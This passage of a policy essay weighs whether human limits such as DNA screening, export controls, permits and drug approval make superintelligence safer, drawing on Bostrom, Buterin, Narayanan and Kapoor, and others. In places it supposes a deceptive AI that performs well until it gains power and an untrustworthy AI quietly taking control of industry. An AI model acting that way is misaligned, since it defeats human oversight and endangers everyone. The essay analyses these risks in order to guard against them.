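The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026). A criminal group is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the threat of losing one is unlikely to deter it. The policy can still obstruct the group if suppliers screen every customer, and suppliers that also serve federally funded laboratories may do this for convenience. A supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

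NTI wants Congress to extend the requirement to every supplier by combining two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. Major American DNA companies support legislation covering the whole domestic market, partly because they now compete with firms that skip the checks. In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A statute would be harder to undo than the present policy, which a later president can revise.

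Screening coverage is lower worldwide. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers. Some of the others may screen without saying so. Many work in poorer countries whose governments have not yet considered the issue. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would require screening and reporting, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) suggest in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep American customers.

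Screening may also become less reliable as AI and laboratory techniques advance. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the plans of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on screening. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Because it accepts that new technology could weaken screening, it is also starting work on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and supplies of live pathogens.

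Export controls and licences cover other inputs. More than 40 countries coordinate export controls on dangerous pathogens, chemicals and related equipment through the Australia Group, founded in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons. American laboratories must register with the government before holding the most dangerous pathogens, and their staff must pass a security check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) calls DNA screening and export controls the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful biological agents from scratch, but warns that enforcement is not keeping up as the work gets easier.

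The need for skilled and reliable people can also be a barrier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed even though it had plenty of money and scientifically trained members. AI could supply some of the expertise such a group lacked, and robots might eventually replace some of the helpers who could make mistakes or go to the police. Preventing attacks would then depend more on controlling materials.

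None of these controls would stop a computer attack or the kind of political persuasion Kokotajlo describes. Their main physical input is computing power. Governments can restrict exports of advanced chips, and data centre owners can watch for unauthorised use, but neither measure helps much if a misaligned AI is already running on its developer's own machines.

### Which limits also prevent misuse?

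A human limit obstructs someone who ignores the law only if another person controls something the offender needs, or if inspectors can see the project and stop it.

| Limit | Effect on lawful users | Effect on someone who ignores the law |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials and approval | Years of delay | Almost none |
| Certification of cars and aircraft | Often years of delay | Little, except that police can stop an uncertified machine |
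| Hospital purchasing and community consent | Months to decades of delay | Almost none |
| Permits for large factories and power plants | Often years of delay | Some, because large sites are hard to hide |
| DNA screening | Usually a short check | Substantial if nearly all suppliers take part |
| Licences for pathogens and nuclear materials | Paperwork, security and inspections | Substantial, especially for nuclear materials |
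| Export controls | Paperwork, and sometimes a refusal | Some, depending on enforcement and other suppliers |

The rules that delay lawful users longest mostly do little to stop criminals. A government could halve the time it takes to approve a heart drug without making it easier for a criminal to obtain a pathogen. Dropping DNA screening would save drug developers very little time but would remove one of the few checks on people who never apply for approval.

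## Does slow deployment make superintelligence safer?

Drug approval and building permits could protect people from lawful companies that put a superintelligence's inventions to use faster than anyone can check them, but they do little to stop criminals. They also delay vaccines and other defences. Whether these delays make people safer overall depends on which inventions are delayed and what people do in the meantime.

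### How delay could help

When a technology spreads slowly, its faults appear while few people have it. Suppose 1,000 people have a new implant, and its worst side effect appears after a year. If the number of users doubles every six months, about 4,000 people will have the implant when the first of them falls ill. If it doubles every month, about four million will. In general, if *N* people have a product now, the number of users doubles every *T* months and the harm takes *L* months to appear, the number exposed by then is

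*N* × 2^(*L*/*T*).

Delaying the implant's first use does much less good unless someone runs tests during the delay. A drug produces evidence every month it is in a trial, but none while it waits in a regulator's queue.

Slow adoption might also expose faults in the AI itself. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. They imagine someone sending a robot to a shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before giving it an important task.

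Slow deployment would catch an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but a deceptive AI would do its tasks perfectly until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, which they think developers can address by looking inside the system and using other AIs to detect lies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that people can keep an AI under control without first giving it the right goals.

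The two camps do agree that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*). Human limits help with this, because an AI that needs a permit for each new factory can't quickly gain control of thousands of them.

Slower deployment would also give governments more time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

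Slower deployment would also make a temporary lead matter less. Suppose one country starts building robot factories six months before its rival. If output doubles every year, the leader will produce 1.4 times as much as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader will produce 64 times as much and may no longer need to bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of having all of it. They could make that deal only while neither knew who would win, and slower growth would keep them uncertain for longer.

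### How delay could do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts this for jobs but doubts that it makes AI safe. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They expect protection to come from resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm.

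Their original essay divides policies for resilience into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building knowledge, for example through research on AI's risks and technical expertise in government
- preparing specific defences, such as early warning systems
- spreading AI widely, including through models that anyone can download, so that defenders have it and no single company or regulator controls it.

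They think the first three would help whatever AI becomes, but admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from computer security. When self-copying programs began to spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and repairing it faster. Attackers could use the same testing tools, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI models would gain a few months at most, since downloadable models soon catch up.

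But resilience depends on the slow organisations that Narayanan and Kapoor describe elsewhere. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and these are among the last places to adopt anything new. The backlog of software flaws that Anthropic's models found shows how far defenders can fall behind even when a repair needs nobody's approval. If attackers adopt AI immediately and hospitals take ten years, slow diffusion makes hospitals less safe.

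Narayanan and Kapoor also explain that governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict an AI company with a single order.

Delay can also make people complacent. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He proposes preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI showed signs of causing a catastrophe. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. Such a pause would begin when people were alarmed. Slow drug approvals and building permits instead keep daily life looking normal, so the public may see little reason to use the extra time.

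Armed forces would not have to wait to deploy new technology. Buterin considers them the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and points out that governments usually exempt their militaries, and companies that work closely with them, from safety rules. His chip scheme would make exemptions difficult, since the weekly permission would cover either every chip or none. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, so their case for slow adoption doesn't cover the organisations with the most dangerous equipment.

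Slow deployment might make societies less cautious by delaying the growth of incomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that people spend more on safety as they get richer and that rising incomes make war less likely. If AI's benefits arrived before its worst dangers, richer voters might insist on more protection. This effect is probably too slow to matter much if the dangers come within a few years.

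### Challenges that would not wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse list problems that rapid progress could create faster than institutions can answer them. Ordinary approval and consent requirements would slow only some of these:

| Challenge | Would the usual human limits slow it? |
|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Hardly, and they would delay vaccines |
| Armies of small drones | Only if they applied to armed forces |
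| Persuasion by AI | Hardly, because software seldom needs a permit |
| A seizure of power using AI | Partly, because they slow factories but not surveillance software |
| AI systems that may have feelings | No, because developers need nobody's approval to create them |
| A race for resources in space | Yes, where governments license launches |

There might be little warning of a drone attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. A ruler with an automated army would also not need to keep soldiers loyal.

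MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that people can leave all these problems to a well-behaved superintelligence. Some of the problems will arrive before it does. For others, the best chance to act will have passed, because treaties take years to negotiate and most of the people in office when superintelligence arrives will have taken office earlier. An AI adviser may also be little use to a minister whose department isn't allowed to buy it. They therefore want governments to remove the purchasing and data rules that keep officials from using advanced AI. Anyone who hopes that delay will give institutions time to respond should agree, since those rules also slow the response.

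### Four situations

The value of delaying deployment depends on whether the AI is trustworthy, meaning that it is honest and does what its operators intend. Nobody can yet establish this for a superintelligence, so governments have to choose their rules without knowing whether it is trustworthy.

| | Human limits hold | Human limits fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy AI** | People keep a say, and regulators catch honest mistakes. Many patients die waiting for treatments that work. | Cures and cheap goods arrive quickly. Mistakes reach millions of people, objectors lose their say, and whoever commands the AI gains power fast. |
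| **Untrustworthy AI** | The AI gains factories and robots slowly, so people have more chances to catch it. They lose some useful products, and it can still act through computers. | People get real benefits at first, because the AI has reason to seem helpful. It may control much of industry before anyone notices the danger. |

A trustworthy AI could still be dangerous if the wrong person controlled it. An AI that obeyed a dictator would pass every test of honesty. Permits would slow the dictator only if someone else had the power to refuse them.

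Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to measure the cost of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he expects superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He compares launching it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average when

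(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That model compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, the best choice is usually to wait a few years at most. A short wait is enough if research makes AI safer very quickly, and waiting gains little if research achieves almost nothing. For many cases, he advises developing the AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

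Bostrom's model counts only people who are already alive, a view he says he would not endorse all things considered. Bostrom (2003) counted all the people who might ever live and concluded that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The acceptable delay therefore depends greatly on how much future generations count.

Bostrom's planned pause also differs from a slow approval system because it can end when researchers have finished their safety work, while the wait for drug approval doesn't depend on their progress. To justify a delay, its defenders need to show that it makes a catastrophe less likely.

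Suppose a trustworthy AI's medicines would save ten million lives a year, and human limits delay them by five years, at a cost of 50 million lives. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the AI is untrustworthy and will kill all eight billion people unless the limits stop it. If *r* is the chance that they do, the limits save more lives than they cost when

0.1 × *r* × 8 billion > 0.9 × 50 million,

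or when *r* is above about 6%. Permits for robot factories might achieve that, because they limit the AI's physical power. A five-year wait for a heart drug probably would not, unless the AI had hidden a slow-acting poison in a pill that billions of people took. The calculation therefore favours different rules for different technologies over a general slowdown.

### Strict rules for AI models, looser rules for their products

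Amodei proposes one such division, with strict tests for AI models and lighter requirements for their products. Outside testers would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only because of these dangers.

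The division makes sense because a bad drug harms the people who take it, while a bad model could harm everyone. But it makes the model tests much more important. If a deceptive AI passed them and regulators had also relaxed the rules for its products, people would have lost both protections.

Under Amodei's plan, the testers would work for a government agency or for government-authorised private firms. The compute threshold could go out of date. Buterin makes a similar criticism of SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million.

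Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism, and he has reason to. The American government designated his own company, Anthropic, a supply chain risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a worrying example of state control over AI. Limiting the government to four dangers would give a company something to argue in court, but officials would still decide how much risk was unacceptable. A government could also approve a dangerous model because it wanted to use it.

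### Defence first

Buterin would speed up technologies that protect people and spread power widely, instead of slowing everything down. He calls this d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months. Buildings already filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and about 60% of people wear masks when the devices warn them and stay at home when they test positive.

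The arithmetic is the same as for vaccination. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, any mix of measures that cuts transmission by more than 60% ends the outbreak. Air filters and masks don't need years of clinical trials, so they could be in place before a vaccine existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend similar preparations, including stockpiles of protective equipment and far-UVC lamps. These lamps kill germs with ultraviolet light that seems to do little harm to skin and eyes, but someone still has to persuade schools and offices to install them.

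It is hard to say which technologies are defensive. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a perfect missile shield would let its owner launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation, so a rival might attack before the shield was finished. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Some scientists make viruses more dangerous to prepare for pandemics, and Buterin notes that such research may have caused the last one.

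Buterin doesn't want a central authority to choose. He has seen public votes on funding turn into popularity contests and expert panels favour people they know. In his latest scheme, jurors make small comparisons, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend those judgements to thousands of other projects. This might work for sharing out donations, but it would be much harder to defend in court as a reason to let one company skip a safety test.

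For now, investors and AI companies make many of these choices. According to 80,000 Hours, Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies, started a programme for defensive technology after Buterin's first essay on the subject. The newsletter *AI #161 Part 2* reports that OpenAI's foundation chose OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to lead its work on "AI resilience".

Wrongly labelling a technology as defensive does less damage if the label affects only funding. A donor might waste money on a useless gadget, whereas a regulator might exempt a dangerous product from checks because its maker called it defensive. Buterin also suggests holding companies liable if an AI hijacks their computers or laboratory equipment and causes a catastrophe. This would give them a reason to buy whatever protection works, without anyone having to label technologies as defensive.

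### Vaccines approved in advance

A pre-approved pathway lets a regulator do much of its work before a pandemic. European regulators tried this with influenza by reviewing "mock-up" vaccines made with one strain, on the understanding that companies would swap in the pandemic strain when it appeared. A new H1N1 virus emerged in April 2009, and the European Union authorised the first vaccines against it that September.

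One of them, Pandemrix, caused narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in a small number of people. Finnish researchers estimated that it affected about one in 16,000 vaccinated children and teenagers. A trial would have needed about 48,000 young people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, so ordinary approval would almost certainly have missed it too. But because approval was fast, about 30 million Europeans received the vaccine before doctors recognised the problem. A pathway like this needs a good system for reporting side effects from the first day.

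The method suits small changes to a familiar vaccine. In August 2022 the FDA authorised COVID-19 boosters for new variants before human trials of those exact versions had finished, relying on animal tests and on trials of similar boosters. A superintelligence might invent a new kind of vaccine, with which regulators would have much less experience. They could prepare by testing that kind of vaccine on common diseases before a pandemic. Amodei also thinks faster approval could help with biodefence, which matters because he expects attackers to have a strong advantage in biology.

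Health regulators would normally decide what counts as a pandemic countermeasure, and companies would press them to broaden the definition. A rule that opened the pathway only during a declared emergency would help, but a declaration can stay in force after the danger has passed. The FDA could still issue emergency authorisations for COVID-19 products after the US public health emergency ended in May 2023.

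Political pressure can also remove a defence. In August 2025 the American health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA technology had produced the first successful COVID-19 vaccines. A pathway shared by several countries would better survive a change of government in one of them, since the others could keep the factories and test results up to date.

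### Slower rules for what nobody can undo

The case for demanding more evidence before anyone releases a gene drive also applies to anything else that copies itself or can't be reversed, because people may get only one chance to object.

Mirror bacteria are a clear example. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, so immune systems might not recognise them and natural predators might not be able to eat them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. The warning is more credible because some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that research. It was also fairly easy to accept, because nobody yet makes money from mirror bacteria.

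Such restraint doesn't have to be permanent. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the genes of different organisms. The United States issued safety rules two years later and loosened them as the work proved less dangerous than some had feared. Those experiments took place in closed laboratories, where researchers could learn from small mistakes, but even one escape of mirror bacteria might do unacceptable harm.

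MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary international ban on sending probes to settle other star systems. They calculate that the Sun gives off enough energy in less than a minute to launch ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light. Whoever arrives first could be hard to dislodge, so a single launch might permanently decide who owns a star system. Waiting a few decades would lose very little by comparison, since most of the galaxies within reach would take billions of years to get to.

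No single body has the authority to decide which technologies belong under the slower rules. National regulators could start by asking whether a technology can make more of itself without people's help, and whether the harm would end if its makers stopped producing it. Scientists could answer these questions more objectively than they could judge whether a technology was defensive. An international agreement would still be necessary, because one country's mirror bacteria would not stay within its borders.

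Robot factories that build more robot factories would be the hardest test. The slower rules would seem to apply because the factories copy themselves, but they are also the main source of the explosive growth some economists expect. Their owners would argue that anyone can switch off a factory, which would be true as long as people controlled the switch. Governments that lost almost nothing by giving up mirror bacteria would face far more pressure to exempt the factories, especially if a rival country was already building them.
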